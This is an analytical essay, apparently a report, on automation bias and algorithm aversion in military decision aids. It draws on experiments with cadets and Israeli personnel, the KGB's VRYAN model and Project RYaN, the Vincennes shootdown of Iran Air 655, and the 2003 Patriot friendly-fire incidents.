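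Two hypothetical cadets each receive correct advice ten times. The first was already right eight times and accepts both corrections. The second was already right five times and accepts only two of the five corrections. Both kept their answers eight times, so this method gives them the same score for algorithm aversion, although the first refused no corrections and the second refused three. Since the West Point cadets were initially more accurate than the civilians, the two groups' equal scores could hide a lower rate of real refusal among the cadets.

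It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people. But in the statistical model, only being at West Point predicted whether someone would follow wrong advice, while background in AI and attitudes towards it did not.

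That could reflect training, but the groups also differed in nationality and the year they took part. The cadets had volunteered at the request of the director of a compulsory course, who offered them a little extra credit. They may have tried harder than people filling in an online survey. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to train a random half of a class and test everyone afterwards.

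### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI decision aid used in military targeting, copying its interface and functions, for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They used it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

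*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision aid. More detailed information eliminated the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

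This experiment has the most relevant sample of these experiments. Its participants distinguished between sources and were warier of the machine when more lives were at risk, which counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends.

To call this algorithm aversion, as defined earlier, we would need to know how accurate the machine was compared with the officers. If they were equally accurate, the participants had no good reason to prefer the officers. If the machine was wrong more often, or the participants had reason to think so, their caution may have been justified. Greater caution about collateral damage is reasonable, but it would normally apply to human advice as well.

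A gap between two approval rates also can't show that either rate is right. If half of the proposed strikes were mistaken, and participants approved 80% of the officers' proposals and 70% of the aid's, they would be trusting the aid less than the officers but still approving far too many of its strikes. To rule out automation bias, the researchers would need to use scenarios with known errors that a careful participant could find, and count how many participants found them.

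### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so they contradict each other less than it appears from their conclusions. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, Kahn and colleagues separated correct from incorrect advice, and the Israeli experiments compared approval of strikes. The same person could show modest automation bias on one measure and strong algorithm aversion on another.

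Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the stakes. Shereshevsky cites research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings. Misidentifying a picture of an aircraft has no obvious victim, whereas the Israeli participants had to consider who would die. But both were exercises that put nobody at risk. People may be more cautious about an imagined strike than a real one, because refusing it has no consequences. In war, an officer who refuses a correct recommendation may leave a missile launcher free to fire at his own side.

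Responsibility is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a worry that soldiers who can blame a machine for mistakes will take less care to avoid them. Participants in an experiment don't have to answer for their mistakes, so they have no need to blame the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, which might increase reliance on advice because checking takes time. Participants were about three to four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, when they had seven seconds instead of ten and a worse view of the aircraft. The worse view alone would make it sensible to follow advice more often. The harder rounds also always came last, so participants may have been tired or bored.

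All these participants also knew that researchers were recording their answers. People who know they are being observed tend to behave as they think they are expected to, and most soldiers know they are expected to question a machine before approving a strike. Israeli personnel had particular reason to know this if they had followed the public controversy over AI targeting in Gaza. Being observed could therefore have made participants more sceptical of the aid than they would be on an ordinary shift, though it may have had the opposite effect on cadets who thought their instructors wanted them to embrace new technology.

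The aircraft experiments may underestimate automation bias because people had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. This encourages them to look at the evidence for themselves and gives them a position to defend. A fielded aid more often shows its conclusion first, for instance as a labelled symbol on a map, and the user then looks at the image knowing what it is supposed to contain.

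### What explanations change

In the Israeli experiments, explaining the aid's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Of these two effects, only the more thoughtful evaluation is clearly an improvement.

Suppose an aid is right 90 times in 100, and a user who rejected 30 of its answers at random now receives explanations and rejects only ten. If those ten are still random, he accepts nine of the aid's ten errors, and 82 of his final answers are right. If the explanations help him spot errors, the ten might include eight of them, and 96 of his final answers are right. The acceptance rate is 90% in both cases, so a researcher who measures only acceptance can't tell whether the explanations improved the user's judgment or only made him more compliant.

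Even the compliant user does better than before, when he had only 66 right, but the whole improvement comes from the aid's accuracy. If the aid were right only half the time, accepting more of its answers at random would not help him, however persuasive the explanations were.

In a controlled study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent's recommendations were relatively easy to explain. Self-rated experts still engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations if the agent presented them differently each time, so presentation alone could affect acceptance. However, the recommendations concerned user-interface settings, and choosing those is very different from judging an enemy's intentions.

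Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

In a fusion system, an explanation is most useful if it gives the user something to check, such as the age of a photograph. More detail doesn't always help, since a long list of reports that all come from one mistaken informant may make the error more convincing.

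The US Navy pursued a related idea in the 1990s in its programme on tactical decision making under stress, set up after the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Its prototype decision aid displayed the evidence for and against an assessment of an aircraft. Evidence against a conclusion is particularly useful to someone deciding whether to trust it, and a system built to justify its recommendations may leave that evidence out.

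A good test of explanations would include wrong recommendations with plausible explanations, because those matter most in use. The explanations improve judgement if people reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones. If people accept more of both, the explanations have only made the aid more persuasive.

### The hundredth decision of a shift

Such experiments rely on vignettes, short invented scenarios that capture a person's first few encounters with an aid. The West Point cadets made ten identifications, and the median time for the whole survey was 12 minutes. Operators of a real system may work with it for months, and much of what they believe about it comes from that experience.

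Experience with a reliable aid can make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking an aid that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error. In the aircraft experiments, by contrast, about half of the advice was wrong, so an attentive participant could have become suspicious within a few rounds.

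Short experiments can't easily test how people handle a reliable aid's mistakes. If an aid is right 99% of the time, about 90% of participants (0.99¹⁰) would see no errors in ten rounds and so would provide no evidence on this question. Researchers can add errors, but then they are studying a less reliable aid. They can also run thousands of rounds, but few volunteers would tolerate that.

An operator who makes one decision a minute over an eight-hour shift would make 480 decisions, and the same aid would be wrong in about five of them. To catch all five errors, he would have to check the other 475 recommendations just as carefully. He might do this for the first hour, but by the hundredth decision he may have stopped opening the source images. If a researcher asked, he would still sincerely say that he checks everything.

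Reviewers also come under pressure when they have many cases to check. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by contrasting a traditional process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. One officer reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, and any extra time spent on a doubtful one would leave less for the others. Participants in the aircraft rounds never had to make that choice. The reports that Maven's users routinely accept its output come from this kind of high-volume work, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute them.

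Operators also don't decide alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure relies too much on the algorithm without showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could also show whether a second reviewer checks a recommendation or assumes that the first one did.

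A more direct method would be to plant known errors in operators' normal workload and count how many they catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A military version would have to withdraw each false target before anyone could act on it, so a long, realistic exercise would be a safer place to start. Researchers could measure the miss rate at the hundredth decision as well as the first, under the same workload and without telling operators when they were being tested.

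## The KGB's computer model of a surprise nuclear attack

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began running a decision aid called VRYAN for the country's leaders. The name came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program compared Soviet and American strength, and the KGB expected it to show when the United States might be tempted to strike first.

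The fullest public account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the US president on intelligence. It reviews how US intelligence handled signs in the early 1980s that Soviet leaders feared an attack. The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

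### An index of Soviet strength

According to the Board, in the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, and software continually reprocessed them. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

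The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo once a month.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against a US first strike |
| 45 | The score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the KGB and military leaders would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security |

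Some KGB officers had expected technological progress to raise the score over time, but it fell.

The model dealt mainly with capability, so a score of 45 was not a probability of attack. KGB analysts supplied the intent by assuming that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, and data on budgets and labour could not test that assumption. Because the index included the economy, a bad year for Soviet industry could have brought the Soviet Union closer to the critical level even if the United States had done nothing.

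### What supported the weights and thresholds

The Board did not have the list of elements but understood that they came from the factors Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. That war is a reasonable guide to what helps a country survive years of conventional fighting, but a poor one to whether a government will launch nuclear missiles. Warning systems are hard to validate because attacks of any kind are rare, and the designers of this one had no past nuclear missile attacks to test it against.

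An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the index is a simple weighted average of three factors:

| Factor | Soviet strength (US = 100) | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 90 | 60% | 20% |
| Economy | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Technology | 20 | 20% | 60% |
| **Index** | | **66** | **38** |

With the same data, the model rates the Soviet Union as safe under the first set of weights and in critical danger under the second. An expert could defend either set. The Board's report doesn't explain why the critical level was 40 rather than 30 or 50, so the five points between the 1984 score and the critical level may have meant very little.

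The Board argues that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. It cites US simulations in which Soviet forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime aims. The simulations support the KGB's general worry about weakness, but they don't validate the index, because they counted surviving warheads while the index scored a whole economy. A quarter of 6,100 is still about 1,500 warheads, which would have given any American president a strong reason not to attack.

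The KGB could have partly checked the model against the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not attack the Soviet Union. It could have estimated the index for those years and asked why a low score had not led to war. The Board reports no such test.

It is hard to see what later event would have counted against the model. By 1984 the score was far below the level the experts considered safe, and no attack had come. If the score had dropped below 40 without an attack, the experts could have replied that the model identified dangerous conditions but did not predict a date. If Soviet leaders had responded to a low score by striking first, nobody would have learned whether the United States had planned to attack.

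### Project RYaN

The Board also uses the name VRYAN for a worldwide intelligence-gathering effort that began two years after the model came into use. Historians usually call it Operation or Project RYaN. In May 1981, KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research organisation that publishes declassified records, released the text of his speech from KGB archives in Ukraine.

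*Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) presents 233 pages of documents about the project from the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. They include a catalogue of 292 indicators, grouped as political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. By 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to varying degrees.

| | The VRYAN model | Project RYaN |
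|---|---|---|
| Question | How strong is the Soviet Union compared with the United States? | Is the West preparing to attack? |
| Start | In use from 1979 | Launched in 1981 |
| Inputs | 40,000 weighted elements | Officers' reports on indicators |
| Warning level | A score below 40 | None known |
| Main public evidence | The Board's report | KGB and Stasi documents, and a defector's account |

Some of the indicators made sense. For example, officers watched two presidential aircraft whose electronics were built to work during a nuclear war. Nate Jones, who analyses the documents, thinks the full catalogue makes the project look more rational than earlier accounts did. Other indicators described how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would have prepared for war, for example by stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, suggests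 that the designers drew on memories of Germany's surprise invasion in 1941. He adds that the KGB and the Stasi wanted agents close to the people who would decide on war, and without them had to rely on things that anyone could see and count.

Fischer found no sign that the two services ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights, so the catalogue was probably separate from the model's 40,000 weighted elements. The Board writes that even trivial reports from abroad went into "the data base", but it doesn't say whether they could change the monthly score.

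### How a blood drive became a warning

The Board's account of the KGB station in London shows how the project generated its own evidence. After Andropov's speech, a special KGB institute had until November 1981 to draw up the first requirements. It asked for more time but didn't get it, and some officers abroad thought the requirements were poorly conceived.

In February 1983, Moscow sent the KGB's London station a fuller directive. The National Security Archive counts seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, which included finding out how much blood was in blood banks. It judges that many of the tasks would have been very poor indicators of an attack, though watching missile depots might have revealed a real one. Moscow also required a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new.

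The station then learned of a local campaign for blood donors and reported it because it matched an item on the list. Blood services hold such campaigns in peacetime, so the news was almost worthless as a sign of war. None of the political officers working on the project in London believed that an attack was close, and two had complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but the reports did not include these doubts.

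KGB field reports usually left out specific sources, and these also gave little context. Moscow praised the blood-donor report as especially interesting, which showed the station what to send next. In March 1984, the station took a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. The same month, a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report.

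Moscow received similar reports from Soviet military intelligence and from allied services. The officers were all looking for the same kinds of sign, because Moscow had asked them to. Their reports may still have looked like independent confirmation, since different officers had observed different things in different countries. This form of double counting is hard to detect, because each report can be true and new even though the same fear determined which facts the officers collected.

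Officers could have corrected this in their fortnightly reports by regularly writing that they had found no war preparations. Instead, they sent whatever they could find, and the London residency often missed the deadline.

Some of the alarming material may have come from the United States. The FBI told the Board that US agencies running double agents had sometimes handed over documents that could suggest an ability and intention to strike first.

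Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called the process a vicious circle. His colleagues passed on warnings they didn't believe because they were following a procedure that gave them no good way to report disbelief, so automation bias does not explain their behaviour.

### The war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Several signs in the later Stasi catalogue, such as large exercises and changes in communications, would appear both during an exercise like this and before a real attack, so they could do little to distinguish the two. The February directive had also warned that NATO might use manoeuvres as cover, which made the exercise itself a reason for suspicion.

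Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The Board reports that Soviet forces used helicopters to move nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units, and stopped all flights except intelligence flights. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board calls this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack.

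Assessments still differ on how frightened those leaders were. In 1984, US intelligence agencies said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and the agencies treated the leaders' public alarm as propaganda. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had not put all its forces on a war footing. The Board objects that a government afraid of provoking an attack might prepare quietly, and that analysts had assumed units were at normal readiness when they had no information about them. It concludes that the fear was genuine, though its depth is "difficult to gauge". The National Security Archive also considers the fear real but finds no evidence that the Soviet Union was about to launch nuclear weapons.

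Soviet leaders seem to have been less fearful in private than their speeches suggested. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He thought it wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union, but added that he might be wrong. In May 1983, after Andropov had become Soviet leader, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

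Fischer has changed his emphasis as new documents have appeared. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, concluded that the war scare was "for real". In his later comments on the Stasi documents, he says that the stark tone of the cables Gordievsky published had mesmerised him and others. He still believes that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, but describes them as nervous rather than terrified.

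### How much the model mattered

Even if the fear was real, the model may not have caused it. The Board says that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare, but it also says that the model's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". The Board found no military plan linked to the model's score. It suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers, which is plausible but only a guess.

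Fischer's 1997 study, citing a newspaper article, says that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Andropov launched Project RYaN a few months later, so the estimate could have influenced his decision. But Fischer considers the project's origins unclear, and Gordievsky attributed the project to Ronald Reagan's rhetoric and Soviet paranoia. The Board also reports that a group of technical advisers had persuaded Andropov that the country would keep falling behind, so he could have reached the same conclusion without a computer.

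Later events suggest that leaders did not depend heavily on the model. If they had relied mainly on its score, they should have become more alarmed as it approached 40. Yet the Board finds that the sense of urgency in the KGB was already fading by mid-1984, the year the score reached 45. It thinks the most important reason was probably that the expected attack had not happened. In January 1985, a senior officer in Moscow answered a question about the project with "a strong Russian expletive". This evidence is limited because the Board doesn't give the month of the 1984 reading or any later scores.

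The project's bureaucracy kept growing after the fear of an attack had faded. The KGB approved 300 posts for it in 1984, according to Schaefer and colleagues, and monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. A September 1987 report, whose title referred to signs of a sudden nuclear attack, covered the elimination of nuclear missiles.

### Evidence from an adversary's files

The Board's report is good evidence of what well-informed Americans believed about the model in 1990. They had some grounds for confidence, since a 1988 US intelligence estimate described the information on VRYAN as incomplete but reliable and consistent. Soviet and East German records have since confirmed much of what the Board wrote about Project RYaN, including a new KGB section with 50 officers. These records make the Board's sources on the model somewhat more credible, but they don't confirm the figures of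 40,000, 45 or 40.

Because of the deletions, readers can't tell whether those figures came from several people with direct knowledge or from one person whose story reached Washington by several routes. The report's most alarming claim is that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. It follows a blacked-out passage, so it could describe anything from an agreed policy to one officer's opinion.

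Other sources only partly agree with the Board's account. Gordievsky also described a large computer model that weighed military, economic and psychological factors, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. There may have been two models, or one of the sources may have been wrong about who ran it. The Stasi documents mention unsolved software problems in Project RYaN, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, noted that Soviet computer projects sometimes never got past the concept stage. The model may therefore have worked less smoothly than the Board's description suggests.

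The Board's reasoning also partly resembles the KGB's. It chose to treat many odd Soviet actions, including longer military service in Poland and air-raid drills in factories, as a pattern, although some had innocent explanations individually. Its case was much stronger than one based on blood drives, because it also had secret Soviet orders and speeches. But it was writing to show that earlier analysts had dismissed the danger too easily, and it calls its account a plausible interpretation rather than the final word.

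The Board recommended that future estimates set out each major explanation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could have considered propaganda the most likely explanation for the Soviet alarm and still advised caution with military exercises, because ignoring a genuine fear could have led to war. The same method would have helped the Politburo, which received a single score each month. The KGB's copies of those monthly reports, with any notes Politburo members made on them, would be much better evidence of the model's influence than anything now public.

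## Air defence: the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The ship and the batteries used similar software, but the errors differed. The computer on the *Vincennes* correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. The crew of the battery that hit the Tornado accepted a computer's false report of an incoming missile.

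### From radar track to missile

An air-defence system first turns repeated radar measurements into a track, which has a number, a course, a speed and usually a height. It then sends a radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Military aircraft use Mode II, but any aircraft can use Mode III, so a Mode III reply doesn't rule out a warplane.

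Identification rules then label the track. One rule on the *Vincennes* labelled an unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. An airliner would never meet those conditions. (Distances at sea here are in nautical miles.)

Ranking depends partly on how soon a target could do harm. An aircraft 20 miles from a ship and flying straight at it at 360 knots arrives in 3 minutes 20 seconds. If it carries a missile with a 13-mile range, it can fire after 70 seconds.

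The last step matches weapons to targets. Roux and van Vuuren distinguish systems that give the best weapon to each threat in turn from those that look for the best overall combination. Suppose one launcher has a 90% chance of hitting aircraft A and an 80% chance of hitting aircraft B, while a second has an 80% chance of hitting A and a 30% chance of hitting B. Giving A the better launcher leaves a 27% chance of hitting both (0.9 × 0.3). Swapping the launchers raises it to 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

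Crews can leave more or less of this to the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the settings on Patriot with those on Aegis, the system on the *Vincennes*:

| Division of work | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
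| Software picks out threats, crew decides whether to fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

### Seven minutes in the Gulf

The main account of the Iran Air shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the airliner's track second by second. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that warplanes also used.

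| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, at 900 feet | The crew are firing at the gunboats |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | An operator reports a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to headquarters; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire past the point where he had planned to shoot |
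| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An officer or sailor tracking the air picture begins calling out ranges and, soon after, falling heights |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The mistaken identity began with a real signal, received on a separate device that listened for IFF replies from a chosen area. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left the airport, but the listening area didn't move with the track, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way, so the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Attaching a report to the wrong object in this way is an error of data association. Aegis's record never attached Mode II to the airliner, but the operator announced an F-14 and others repeated the identification.

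The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty suggests that the person calling out the figures misread his small display, or gave ranges that listeners took for heights. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already believe they are under attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that belief. Three other people supported the claim of a descent, but they may not have done so independently. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the claim on without checking the display in front of him.

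Some of this evidence is memory that later events may have altered. One supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but Aegis did not record that altitude until 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreckage fell. The ship's list of recorded radio circuits omits the internal circuit on which the crew discussed the track. The investigators could therefore establish what the aircraft did much more firmly than what each person said about it.

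The ship sent the false account up the chain of command that day, reporting an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. At launch, Aegis had recorded it at 12,950 feet, climbing at 385 knots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor.

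### What the evidence supported

At first, it was reasonable to suspect that the aircraft was a fighter. Iranian F-14s had flown from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, six times between 05:00 and 09:00 GMT. Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave in those hours, and it was 27 minutes late. Warnings of an attack around 4 July and the gun battle made a hostile flight even more likely.

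The later evidence was weaker than it looked. The aircraft did not respond to nine warnings from US ships, but five were sent on a military frequency, and the force's own briefing had said that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it. The other four used the civilian distress frequency without naming the flight, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor it. Silence was therefore likely whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. The lack of detectable radar signals was also likely in either case, since an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

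Identifying an aircraft as an F-14 also did not establish whether it could damage a ship. One officer on the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, judged the track harmless to his own vessel, partly because F-14s had limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier, though, because the aircraft was not flying towards him.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that an attacker might use a civilian code or fly along an air corridor. This is true, but it means almost nothing on the screen could have shown in time that the airliner was not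 a threat. Local orders already labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct, and Crowe said the aircraft's apparent threat was reason enough to fire. Crist had censured one officer, but the US Department of Defense withdrew the censure. *Iran Air Flight 655*, an online encyclopaedia article, reports that some analysts blamed Rogers's aggressiveness, while Iran called the shootdown reckless and accused US forces of repeated provocation. Fogarty was on Crist's staff and did not have the airliner's flight recorder. His report states that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, although its crew's warnings to the airliner placed it in international waters.

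The design of Aegis bears some responsibility for the shootdown, although Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, when the findings leaked, that responsibility had fallen on the operators rather than on the system. The radar worked, but the large screens that Rogers and his advisers used could not show altitude. Anyone who wanted to follow it had to compare successive figures on a smaller readout during a battle. The alert rules covered inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away, but investigators reported that no target triggered them, without explaining why.

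Fogarty recommended considering an altitude display on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to practise against targets that flew like airliners. Crist said he would have the "assumed enemy" order corrected, and the Navy's later decision-aid experiments addressed stress. These measures dealt with specific faults, but ships would still have only minutes to assess an aircraft flying from a nearby coast.

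### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down the second of two Tornados returning to their base in Kuwait, killing its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* gives a non-technical account of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew's own radar appeared to be the target. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for classification as an anti-radiation missile, and according to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew complied with the rules of engagement when they fired.

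Besides reading the symbol, the battery crew checked only for an IFF reply, and that check failed too. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the aircrew. A missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter both give no IFF reply, so the check couldn't tell them apart. At night, with a missile apparently seconds away, the battery crew had little chance of getting a better look.

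The inquiry blamed several factors. In a statement to Parliament, defence minister Caplin (2004) cited the IFF failure, the wide criteria in Patriot's software and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* adds firing doctrine, crew training and the battery's autonomous operation. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from the wider air-defence network, not that the machine fired by itself. FlightGlobal attributes this separation to the state of the battery's communications equipment. With a better connection, the crew might have learned from other units where the Tornados were.

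Wide criteria for identifying missiles are dangerous even when mistakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 returning aircraft briefly resembles an anti-radiation missile and 1 in 500 has a dead IFF transmitter. If the two are independent, 1 flight in 50,000 has both problems, so over 20,000 flights an expected 0.4 friendly aircraft would meet both criteria for a missile. If the enemy fires no such missiles in that period, every track that meets them is friendly. To set the criteria, designers therefore need to know how often the enemy uses the weapon as well as what it looks like on radar.

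A Patriot missile killed the F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, as he was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). The system had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile, so tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him.

In a third friendly-fire incident, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that the board attributed the incidents to a series of failures, "some human and some machine". It found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission, and noted that the Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster.

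A crew that responds slowly to a ballistic missile may lose the people it is defending. But a setting chosen for missile attacks can also be in use when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. Training made this worse, according to criticism that Kahn and colleagues cite, because it stressed "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but that person added little protection if they had been trained to confirm what the system displayed.

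### The Army's crews and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which relied more on automation, with the Navy, which relied more on people. The 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default. On an Aegis ship, several sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even while the software is doing it too. Involving more people can add checks, but on the *Vincennes* several people repeated one operator's mistake, which made it seem better established.

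The evidence that the Navy was sceptical of automation is also weaker than it first appears. One source, a training manual, dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a Patriot crew following that advice would still have fired at the Tornado.

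Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and they treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation. According to Crowe's review, however, Aegis could not identify aircraft types. It recorded a climb and a Mode III code, which people had to interpret. The claim of bias is also doubtful. The crew trusted one electronic reading, the stray Mode II signal, and then failed to consult the computer's altitude reading. They did not consider that reading and reject it, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes their behaviour well.

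The Tornado case is closer to automation bias, but mainly at the organisational level. The crew accepted a false classification, yet they made the IFF check and followed their rules. The people who wrote the criteria, rules and training had decided in advance how little confirmation was enough. Telling the next crew to be more sceptical would not help much if they had only seconds to decide and no other information to check.

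### Encounters without an inquiry

Inquiries like these work backwards from a disaster, so they can't show how often the same behaviour leads to a good result. In April 1988 the USS *Wainwright* fired missiles at an Iranian F-4 fighter that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and damaged it. Flight 655 also kept approaching without answering warnings, but it was an airliner. To learn how reliable these signs are, investigators would need to study many encounters, including those in which nobody fired.

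Some of that information existed. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These figures cover only the aircraft that crews chose to challenge, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, so they don't show that a given aircraft was very probably military. One of the challenges, by the USS *Halyburton* on 8 June, made a British airliner turn into a near miss with another civilian aircraft. The incident led to a formal protest and an American apology, though protests attract much less scrutiny than shootdowns.

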